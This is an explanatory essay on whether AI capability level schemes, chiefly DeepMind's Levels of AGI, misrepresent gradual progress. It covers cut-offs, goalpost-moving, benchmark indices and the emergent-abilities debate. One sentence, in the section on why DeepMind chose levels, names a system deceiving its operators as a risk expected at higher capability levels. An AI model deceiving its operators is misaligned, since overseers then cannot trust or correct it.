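# Whether capability levels distort how people see continuous AI progress

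## What level schemes are and how they could mislead

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence often describe its progress in named levels, much as meteorologists sort hurricanes into categories. Many of these schemes lead up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The underlying abilities mostly grow gradually, and critics think that dividing this growth into steps misleads the public, policymakers and even professional forecasters about it. Defenders answer that raw test scores mean little to most of the people who have to act on them.

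An invented example shows how levels could mislead. A laboratory releases four systems, one a year, and tests each on the same scale from 0 to 100. They score 38, 49, 51 and 68. Someone divides the scale at 50 and labels the lower half Basic and the upper half Advanced. The second system gains 11 points on the first but is still Basic. The third gains only 2 points and becomes Advanced. The fourth gains 17 points, the largest increase, and stays Advanced.

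A level scheme is an ordered set of named levels, here Basic and then Advanced, used to classify AI systems by what they can do. A cut-off, here 50, is the point on a scale where one level ends and the next begins. A placement is the assignment of a system to a level, such as calling the third system Advanced. The score is a continuous measure, meaning that it can rise by any amount and is not itself divided into levels.

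The 2-point step may be noise. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, that an AI system can give wildly different results when it repeats the same task. On a second run the third system might score 49 and be rated Basic again. The score is just as noisy as the level, but it shows that the change is only 2 points.

More cut-offs do not obviously help. Suppose the scale has them at 40, 50 and 60.

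| System | Score | Gain | One cut-off (50) | Three cut-offs (40, 50, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38 | – | Basic | Level 1 |
| Second | 49 | 11 | Basic | Level 2 |
| Third | 51 | 2 | Advanced | Level 3 |
| Fourth | 68 | 17 | Advanced | Level 4 |

With three cut-offs, every release climbs exactly one level. The gains of 11 and 17 points, which the single cut-off hid, now show up, but the 2-point gain between them looks just as big.

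### Levels of amount and levels of kind

Basic and Advanced are levels of amount, since each covers a range on a single scale. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, one of the two best-known AI schemes, grades performance this way. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets cut-offs at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a system can fall anywhere between them.

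OpenAI's five levels, the other well-known scheme, differ in kind. They start with conversation, followed by reasoning and then action, and don't measure a single quantity. Morris and colleagues also list levels that differ in kind, in the same paper as their percentile levels. These are levels of autonomy, in which an AI system goes from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent.

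When levels mark amounts on a scale, their order is certain, because a system can't reach 68 without passing 50. The order of levels that mark different kinds of ability is a guess about how abilities arrive, and it could be wrong, because a system might act on its own for hours while reasoning badly throughout. The objection that levels divide up a smooth quantity also applies only where there is a quantity to divide, so a critic of levels of kind has to argue that each kind comes by degrees too. Systems reason a little, then better, so somebody must decide how much reasoning makes a system a "reasoner", and that decision sets a cut-off even if nobody writes it down.

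Even levels that measure only amount are awkward for general ability, because AI systems have jagged profiles, with very strong and very weak abilities in the same system. The image of jaggedness comes from a field experiment with management consultants, in which AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) takes this experiment as a starting point. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found the same unevenness across ten cognitive domains in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They add that a strength in one domain can compensate for a weakness in another, and that people who mistake this for real breadth may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

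So a general system's level depends on both a cut-off and a rule for combining unlike abilities. The rule can matter a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains, which may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent contain.

The word AGI doesn't settle the rule. According to Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001 as a book title. Definitions have multiplied since. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts them by what they measure: performance on tasks, substitution for human labour, breadth across a psychologist's list of abilities, or speed at learning something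 new. A system can therefore meet one definition and fail another without anyone having made a mistake.

### What critics say levels do

Critics make four complaints about level schemes, often together. Each needs its own evidence, because any one could be true while the others are false.

A false threshold is a cut-off that people treat as a point of real change although nothing special changes there. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, offers a yardstick in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It measures a jump by how many years of past progress would have produced the same improvement. In the invented case, the score had been rising 11 points a year when the third system crossed the cut-off with a gain of 2, which is about two months' worth of progress. The fourth system gained 17 points when the average had fallen to 6.5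 a year, so it delivered more than two and a half years' progress in one. If there was a jump anywhere, it came after the cut-off. (AI Impacts admits that it takes judgement to extrapolate past progress, and four data points would not carry much weight with anyone.)

However, a smooth score does not prove that a threshold is false. A critic also needs to show that the consequences change smoothly, because they can jump even when scores don't. For example, translation software might improve steadily for years and then become reliable enough that a hospital stops having people check its output. A cut-off at that point would mark a real change.

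The strongest published version of the complaint is about AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no capability threshold has particular significance, because technologies take decades to spread through an economy and human institutions decide how much power an AI system gets. They allow that AI systems that improve themselves could bring some discontinuities in impact, and they want early warning of that, but they doubt that any definition of AGI would supply it. Their argument applies to level schemes only to the extent that people read each level as a smaller milestone, and whether they do is an empirical question.

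Goalpost-moving means tightening or loosening the conditions for a label once a system meets them or comes close. The laboratory's rivals would be doing this if they saw the 51 and decided that Advanced really starts at 55, and so would the laboratory if it saw the 49 and decided that 48 was enough. The evidence is mostly when someone published the rule, when the result came in, when the rule changed, and what reason was given for the change. Some changes are legitimate, for instance when the test questions have leaked into a system's training data and a high score no longer means much. Aguilera Briones suggests signs that help to distinguish legitimate changes from goalpost-moving. People making a sound revision set the new rule in advance, record the change, and apply the rule only to future results.

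People moved goalposts long before anyone drew up levels of AGI, so critics who blame the levels would also have to show that they make this easier or more common. In Aguilera Briones's view, spreading the question over several levels leaves no single yes-or-no line to shift, but Google DeepMind's scheme has no fixed procedure for changing the levels or their tests. This is one scholar's scoring, and nobody has yet checked it independently.

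Anchoring is the tendency of a reference point to pull later estimates towards it, even when it should carry no weight. The worry is that forecasters who know the next named level will drift towards it, or will assume that if the last level took a year, the next one will too. Morris and colleagues caution that progress between their levels may be nonlinear. An experiment could test for anchoring by showing two groups of forecasters the same scores, showing only one group the level names, and asking both to estimate the score two years on. If only the estimates of the group that saw the names bunch around the next cut-off, the names caused the bunching. If the two sets of estimates look the same, the worry is unfounded, at least for those forecasters. A forecast of when a system will reach Level 4 is not evidence of anchoring, because the forecaster was asked about Level 4. A cut-off that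 experts chose for a good reason carries information, so some movement towards it may be sensible.

The last complaint is that levels hide gradual change. Between the third system and the fourth, the invented score rises 17 points but the level stays the same. Anyone who follows only the names will think the field made no progress for a year. This too could be tested by giving some readers the names and others the scores, then asking both groups how much the systems improved. Researchers have run roughly similar tests with hurricane categories. The amount of harm will depend on whether the scores are reported with the names, because a reader who sees "Advanced (68)" loses no information.

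### What defenders say levels do

Morris and colleagues present their levels as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Their precedent is the driving-automation levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and they credit those levels with making policy discussions about self-driving cars clearer. Morris and colleagues' levels are a common language only if people who learned them independently put the same system on the same level, so this benefit can be tested, as the costs can.

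Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, question whether a shared vocabulary is neutral. They point out that the best terms for judging risk may not be the best for tracking progress, and that the choice between them depends on which risks one cares about. They also cite sociological research which found that common standards start to shape what they measure once organisations build them into their routines. University rankings are one of their examples, and they cite critics who say the levels of driving automation have the same effect by pushing transport towards one particular future. If they are right, a level scheme could change what laboratories build as well as how people see it, and a test of perception alone would not detect the change in what laboratories build.

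Levels are also easy to remember. After a briefing, people will probably remember "Advanced" better than "51 on the revised scale". The label is memorable because it leaves out detail, which is also why it hides gradual change.

Some defenders of levels value them mainly as triggers for action. Morris and colleagues cite Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, which borrowed the idea of biosafety levels from laboratories and attached containment and deployment measures to each of its own levels. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once tied commercial rights to the term AGI. Anyone who writes a rule has to specify where it starts to apply, so the rule will have a cut-off even if it mentions only a test score. The need for a trigger is therefore a better argument for cut-offs than for named levels. Aguilera Briones points out that people who want a label to trigger precautions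 early can live with false alarms, while people who want a public verdict on whether AGI has arrived cannot. A single cut-off may serve one of those groups badly.

Finally, levels direct attention to the path instead of a single endpoint, which is one of the principles Morris and colleagues list. The idea has some appeal even at OpenAI, whose head, Sam Altman, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thinks of AGI as "like a moment in time" (quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*). Toner (2026), who wants to retire the word "AGI", finds two main uses for it: to predict a phase change, after which everything will be different, and to say that AI still has a long way to go. A scale whose top levels no system has reached can show that AI has a long way to go without predicting a phase change.

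### Distorted compared with what

Capability levels distort people's view of AI progress if some other description would have given them a more accurate one, so whether levels distort depends on which description they are compared with.

Levels show progress better than a yes-or-no definition of AGI does. If the AGI threshold is set at 90 on the invented scale, none of the four systems qualifies, so the definition shows none of the thirty points of progress. Even the crude split into Basic and Advanced showed one change.

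Levels are worse than a single score in one respect, since the score records every gain and levels drop most of them. But a single score for general ability also hides differences between abilities. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) give the example of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on two tests. The model scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts in mathematics and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles. The mean of the two is 0.49, which suggests a system somewhat better than people at both. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 1.38, and most of that rise came from the puzzles, which the averages don't show. Two tests are only an illustration, as the researchers say, but an average of more tests would still hide this kind of detail.

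The remaining option is a profile of many numbers, as Burnell and colleagues propose. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each one, they would report what share of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the system outperforms. A profile gives more detail than any single level but is harder to read. Morris, Altman and colleagues think ten to twenty categories would be about manageable, since fewer could hide peaks and dips and more could be unwieldy. To explain what a profile might show, Burnell and colleagues describe three patterns: a system below the human median on at least one faculty, a system above the median on all ten, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten. These patterns also rely on cut-offs, so hurried readers would soon call them levels.

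## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In Google DeepMind's scheme, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. A system is either narrow, handling one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, handling a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has five levels, plus a Level 0 for things that are not AI.

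| Level | Cut-off | Narrow systems in 2023 | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculators | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
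| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

Deep Blue therefore outranks ChatGPT on performance, but only ChatGPT is in the column that leads to AGI.

The comparison group changes between Emerging and Competent. Emerging systems are compared with unskilled people, and Competent systems with adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, for instance, a system has to be at least as good as the median person who is literate and fluent in English. A system that translates contracts far better than an untrained person and worse than most professional translators doesn't quite fit the wording of Emerging ("somewhat better" than an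 unskilled person), but it fits no other level either. Emerging therefore presumably extends up to the median professional, which makes it a very wide level, and every general AI system in 2023 fell within it.

If skill on a task follows a bell curve, the next cut-offs are more evenly spaced than they look, with the 90th percentile about 1.3 standard deviations above the median and the 99th about 1.0 above the 90th. The Superhuman level is harder to measure because no test can include everyone. In Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal, Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best score in a human sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate.

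### Why DeepMind chose levels

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI before proposing their own, and concluded that a definition should describe the path to AGI and not just an endpoint. They want each level to be linked to its own tests, risks and ways for people to work with the system. They think Expert AGI would probably bring economic disruption and job losses, while the most extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators, are most likely at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. Some risks also shrink at higher levels, since an Expert system should fail at fewer tasks than an Emerging one. A policymaker who thinks only about the endpoint may miss the risks that come before it.

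Levels also make it possible to compare rival definitions of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models already were AGI because they could do so many kinds of things. Morris and colleagues match that view with Emerging AGI. They match Shane Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, with Competent AGI. They match OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with Exceptional AGI. Levels can therefore show, as a yes-or-no definition can't, that two people who disagree about whether ChatGPT was AGI in 2023 agree about what it could do and differ only over which level to call AGI.

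The scheme still treats one level as special. Morris and colleagues write that Competent AGI best fits many earlier ideas of AGI and "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved". They don't explain why this change should come at the 50th percentile rather than the 40th or the 70th. Critics who talk of false thresholds have this kind of claim in mind.

In January 2026 Morris, Altman and colleagues tied AI's consequences less closely to its level. They suggest a very jagged system could transform society long before it is good at everything. They also think AI could replace workers in some sectors before anyone builds Expert AGI, as long as its general abilities are perhaps Competent and its particular strengths suit the work. They still expect a real minimum threshold, because a system with very poor memory or planning probably can't have much impact, however good it is at mathematics.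 They put this threshold somewhere above the Emerging level but have no data on where.

In the 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate and say that an unambiguous placement would need a standard benchmark, meaning an agreed set of tasks. They chose not to propose one because they thought the job needed people from many organisations and disciplines. They also distinguish what a system can do from what people get out of it. They estimate that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, is Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but they think it may be only Competent in practice because most users struggle to write good prompts. However, Expert means the 90th percentile of *skilled* adults, which is a much higher bar than drawing better than most people. If the people who wrote the cut-offs can make this mistake, other raters probably will too.

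### How many tasks are "most tasks"?

Rating a general system means combining many comparisons, unlike rating a chess computer, which takes one. Morris and colleagues say that a Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks" and may do much better on some. They don't specify how many tasks count as "most".

Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally weighted tasks, and a laboratory releases three systems one after another. The first is Competent on 10 tasks, the second on 45 and the third on 55. Each is Emerging on the rest.

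| System | Tasks at Competent | Label if "most" means more than half | Label if a system needs 90 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | Emerging AGI | Emerging AGI |
| Second | 45 | Emerging AGI | Emerging AGI |
| Third | 55 | Competent AGI | Emerging AGI |

If "most" means more than half, the label stays the same through a gain of 35 tasks, then changes once, on a gain of 10. If a system needs 90 tasks to qualify, the label never changes, and the system is still 35 tasks short.

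The paper supports both readings. Morris and colleagues write that testers can assume a system has reached a level once it passes "the majority of the envisioned AGI benchmark" at that level. A few sentences later they decline to set a specific percentage, such as 90 percent, and call the right share an open research question. They expect it to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100, because individual people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent.

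The same passage also contains a stricter standard. To show that a system is not AGI at a given level, they write, it is enough to identify tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. A critic could use that line against the third system, which fails 45 tasks, and arguably against a system that failed only five. The January 2026 paper leans the same way. Morris, Altman and colleagues treat a system's level as the floor of its general capabilities. A literal floor is only as high as the weakest task, so the third system would have to become Competent on all 100. (They speak of a *general* floor, which leaves some room for exceptions.)

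In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that language models were Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple code, and Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. Every reading of "most" gives such a model the same label. The readings give different labels only once a system is Competent on more than half the tasks, and by then its developer has a reason to prefer the loose reading and its rivals the strict one.

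Weighting all tasks equally is also an assumption. Morris and colleagues ask whether some tasks should be required, and their definition of a general system mentions learning new skills. If testers required that ability, a system could pass 95 of the 100 tasks and still be rated Emerging because it could not learn new skills.

Counting tasks also adds a second layer of cut-offs, since each task either reaches the skilled median or doesn't. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, a system is above the median on 10 and at the 48th percentile on 80. If the next version gains three percentile points on each of those 80, the count rises from 10 to 90 and the label changes whether the bar is half or 90 percent, although users would struggle to notice any difference. Conversely, a system could climb from the 5th percentile to the 45th on every task without changing the count. A scheme like this can therefore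 exaggerate change or hide it, and printing the average percentile next to the label would reveal both errors.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) criticizes DeepMind's scheme for treating agents as either narrow or general, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to assess AI agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. Growth from 10 tasks to 45 would be more likely to show up on their scale, but the scale needs four cut-offs on breadth where DeepMind's has one. A scheme can also rate each ability separately, as the OECD's levels do, which avoids the question of what share of tasks an AI must master to count as general.

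### What has happened to the label since 2023

Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at Emerging AGI in 2023. No one appears to have tested a specific newer model against their levels since.

Morris and colleagues revised their paper, renaming Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" with a reference to work from 2025. The revised table still marks Competent AGI as not yet achieved, and the text still dates its assessment of language models to September 2023. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote in 2025 that systems from about 2024 reach only Emerging AGI under the scheme. Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so this is the nearest thing to an update from inside the company, but it is a one-sentence summary with no test behind it. In 2026 Aguilera Briones repeated the Emerging placement and warned that his assessments apply to the systems in his sources from 2024 and 2025, not to newer ones.

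*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) takes up the six principles of the DeepMind paper but sets out three levels of its own, and places the best systems of the day at the first, "Embryonic AGI". It also says that Level 1 "represents the current state-of-the-art AI systems", which, if read as a definition, would keep the best systems at Level 1 forever.

Meanwhile a continuous measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), kept rising. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single ECI score for each model. The scores below are from its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-4 was the strongest model in ChatGPT when Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT on their scale.

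| Model | Date | ECI | Gain | Placement on DeepMind's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – | Emerging AGI (as ChatGPT) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 16.5 | None by name |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 7.7 | None by name |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 17 | None by name |

The index rose 41 points over three and a half years while DeepMind's published label stayed the same. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Anyone who followed only the label would have missed both the gain and the acceleration, so the criticism that levels hide gradual change looks strong here.

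The label may be unchanged because GPT-6 Astra is still Emerging, in which case one very wide level has absorbed 41 points of progress, as critics say levels do. Or the model may be Competent or higher, and the label is unchanged only because nobody ran the test. The index can't show which is true, because it compares models with one another and not with skilled adults, and no formula converts a score of 167 into a percentile. Time horizons, which rate models by the length of task they can complete, are closer to human terms but don't give percentiles either. The answer also depends on how many tasks count as "most". It would therefore be a mistake to assume that today's models still belong at the level ChatGPT was given in 2023.

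The Gemini comparison in the January 2026 paper also shows how fast a placement could change. On visual puzzles, Morris, Altman and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro at roughly the 16th percentile of people. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.47 standard deviations above the human average, which is about the 68th percentile if human scores follow a bell curve. Both models were far above the median in mathematics. If these two tasks were the whole benchmark and the people in the comparison counted as skilled adults, Gemini's lowest score would have crossed the Competent cut-off between the two versions. Neither condition holds, and the researchers give neither model a level.

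They do warn that forecasters who track only the floor could be surprised when a system spikes in one area, so they propose reporting a jaggedness index alongside it. To calculate the index, they express each of a model's scores as a distance from the human average in human standard deviations, cap the distance at three either way, and take the standard deviation of the results across tasks. A model that beats people by the same margin at everything gets zero. On the two tasks, Gemini 3 Pro is both better and more even than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an index of 0.91 compared with 1.50. The scheme's lead author is in effect conceding that a level leaves out something important, though the proposal keeps the level and adds another number beside it.

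Anyone placing a current model on the levels would also have to decide which settings to use. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models on its own composite index, gives GPT-6 Astra 57 points at its highest reasoning setting and 43 at its lowest. Under the 2023 paper's criteria, testers should judge a system by its potential, which suggests the highest setting. But the tests should also resemble real use, and many users will choose a cheaper setting.

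### The 2026 framework without levels

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a cognitive framework by Burnell and colleagues. Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both this paper and the 2023 one. The new paper describes the old levels as "a series of important stages" and what they measure as continuous, and it proposes no levels of its own.

Eight of the paper's ten cognitive faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, keep the tasks private so that no system could train on them, and have an independent party check the tasks and results. People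 would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools.

Burnell and colleagues also want an estimate of uncertainty with every score. Scores vary between runs, and the tasks may be poor or may not isolate the faculty being tested. Suppose a system outperforms 52 percent of people at reasoning, give or take five points. A level that starts at the median would include the system, while the profile would show that it might be above or below the median.

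A profile doesn't average scores across faculties, so it needs no rule about what share of all tasks a system must pass. If the 100 tasks in the earlier example cover the ten faculties equally, a system could be Competent on 90 and fail all ten memory tasks. Under a 90 percent rule, it would be a Competent AGI. A profile would show nine strong faculties and no usable memory, and Burnell and colleagues would expect such a system to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. Within a faculty, someone still has to combine the tasks into one score. The simplest method is to pool the results. Burnell and colleagues think a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question might do better, but they don't settle on one.

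The comparison group also changed, from adults skilled at the task in the 2023 levels to adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues wanted to cover the full range of human ability and to reflect what adults learn through formal education. The change makes a big difference for specialised knowledge, such as law and medicine, which the new framework counts towards memory. A system that knows less law than most lawyers may know far more than most adults, so it could be well above the median in the 2026 profile and short of Competent on the 2023 scale. "Above the median on all ten faculties" and "Competent AGI" are therefore different claims, although both use the 50th percentile.

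Burnell and colleagues still use cut-offs. They sort their example profiles by the median and the 99th percentile, which are also the cut-offs for Competent and Exceptional in the 2023 levels. In the text, they describe their strongest example as reaching the 99th percentile on every faculty, but in the caption of the matching chart, they describe it as beating the best person in the sample. This may be an editing slip, but the same difference separates Exceptional from Superhuman in the 2023 levels.

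So far, the profiles in the paper describe invented systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are not good enough to profile real ones, partly because many are public and partly because they cover attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition badly. They say they are working with academics on new benchmarks. Until someone profiles a real model, the framework can't show progress any better than a label that nobody updates, and the ECI remains more informative despite being a single number.

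### Do the levels stop people moving the goalposts?

Aguilera Briones gives the fullest assessment of the 2023 scheme as a public standard. He graded one example of each of five ways to measure AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria. The criteria are whether competent people could agree on a test's result, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it makes clear if the system must act on its own, whether it specifies the comparison group, and whether the rule keeps its meaning over time. He deliberately did not add up the grades.

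DeepMind's scheme gets a high grade for breadth and for its position on autonomy, which it rates separately from capability. The other three grades are partial. The scheme describes what a good test would look like but doesn't supply one, and it leaves details of the percentiles open. Its grade for keeping its meaning over time is partial because having several levels protects against people moving a single yes-or-no threshold, but the scheme has no procedure for revision. None of the other definitions he graded did better than partial on this criterion.

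The protection is plausible. If the boundary of Competent moved, a system that no longer qualified would still be rated Emerging, which counts as some progress, whereas moving a single threshold would change its label from "AGI" to "not AGI". The 100 tasks show the limit of this protection, because people can apply different boundaries without openly changing the definition. A developer can read "most" as more than half, a rival can read it as 90 percent, and both can quote the paper.

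Aguilera Briones separately records who controls each definition. Google DeepMind wrote this one, and the choice of benchmarks, certification of results and any future revisions remain tied to the company. DeepMind also builds systems that the scheme would rate. He adds that this is not evidence that DeepMind had a strategic motive for the Emerging placement. His caution is justified, because DeepMind put its own Bard and Gemini on the same level as ChatGPT.

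Google DeepMind has made two changes since 2023 that offer a small test of the worry about revision. Renaming the Virtuoso level Exceptional looks harmless. The cut-off stays at the 99th percentile, and a footnote records the change and the reason for it, which is that the new word better captures the level.

The new comparison group is harder to judge. Burnell and colleagues explained why they chose it and published it before they had scores for any real system, as one would expect of an honest revision. But they present the framework as a new starting point rather than a revision of the levels, and don't say whether the old cut-offs still apply. The new group is easier to beat on specialised knowledge, so a laboratory that wanted to announce human-level AI could use the 2026 comparison, while a sceptic could insist on the 2023 one. Google DeepMind has published no rule for choosing between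 them.

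## Emergent abilities, time horizons and the choice of scale

Critics who say that levels break up smooth progress assume that the progress is smooth, which there was good reason to doubt in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

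In one example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Its score then jumped. The score of Google's LaMDA jumped at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. The largest GPT-3 also did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and 540 billion parameters.

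If abilities arrive in jumps, a named level may describe progress better than a curve, because a cut-off at the jump would mark a real change.

### How scoring can create a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task takes L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that the whole answer is right is p to the power L. With 30 steps, it looks like this:

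| Chance that each step is right | Correct steps out of 30, on average | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

The average number of correct steps rises by about a quarter from the top row to the bottom, while the share of perfect answers rises about six-hundredfold. On a test of only 100 questions, a model in the top row would most likely get none completely right, so it would seem unable to do the task at all.

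Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to model size. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and many experiments have found that it falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, they assume that loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−loss), and the chance of getting L tokens right is exp(−L × loss). Plotted against model size on a logarithmic axis, the chance of getting all L tokens right stays near zero for a long stretch and then rises sharply, even though the loss falls smoothly throughout. They admit that a model's errors aren't really independent, but the curve looks much like the published ones. This account also fits an example in Wei and colleagues' list, in which GPT-3 could do three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters but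 needed 175 billion for four and five digits.

Multiple-choice questions have only one step, but their scoring still has a cut-off. On a question with two options, a model gets no marks if it gives the right answer a probability of 49 percent, and full marks at 51 percent. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24.

To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues gave two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions to four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they marked each answer as simply right or wrong, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. When they marked the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, the improvement was smooth. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance under right-or-wrong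 marking.

Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the published examples. Only 5 of its 39 main metrics showed any possible emergence, and just two of them, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92 percent of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice marking, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. Chance may have supplied some of the other cases, because anyone who searches at least 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families will probably find a few odd-looking curves. (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures multiply to 88,000.)

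Schaeffer and colleagues' last experiment most resembles a level scheme. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the error in the rebuilt pictures fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cut-off. With some cut-offs, the networks appeared to learn suddenly how to rebuild pictures, a kind of emergent ability that nobody had reported in image models before.

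In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that all emergent abilities are illusions. They also couldn't query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which had supplied some of the most striking examples.

### Jumps that survive finer scoring

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They warned that all-or-nothing scoring could make small improvements look like a sudden one, and found that the loss on six emergent tasks was improving while the headline score was still near zero. They didn't think this was the whole explanation, because it couldn't be used to predict when the headline score would rise sharply.

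Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the claim about multiple choice. They followed models through training on MMLU and a similar exam, C-Eval, and scored them by accuracy, by the probability given to the correct option, and by the Brier score. On all three measures, ability took off once the model's training loss fell below a certain value. The Brier score improved before then, but was still no better than a random guesser's. A model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in wrong answers, so a smooth curve on this measure doesn't always mean the model has begun to learn the subject.

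Some tasks are also impossible for small models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. A network with fewer layers can't solve it, whichever metric is used. It is unclear how many real tasks are like this.

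*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines the role of chance in training. The researchers trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points and tested them on longer additions than those in their training. Some runs learned the general rule and others didn't, with few in between. To check that strict marking wasn't responsible, they switched to a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, and the results still fell into two clusters. The average over many runs could rise gradually with size because more runs succeed, even though each run either learns the rule or doesn't.

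Researchers have since tried to reconcile the two sides. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation to models that always pick the most likely next token or choose among the few most likely, which the original formula did not cover. It derives a jump from a smooth law for single tokens, and longer answers make the jump sharper. By contrast, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that language models acquire some abilities abruptly. When the researchers overwrote the activity of a few attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text, the model showed an ability before it would have learned it by itself. The ability had apparently been delayed by a single missing component.

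The same paper discusses a hypothesis under which both sides could be right. A model may learn thousands of small skills, each abruptly and at a different time, so that their sum follows a smooth curve. This would explain why the loss changes so regularly while particular abilities surprise people.

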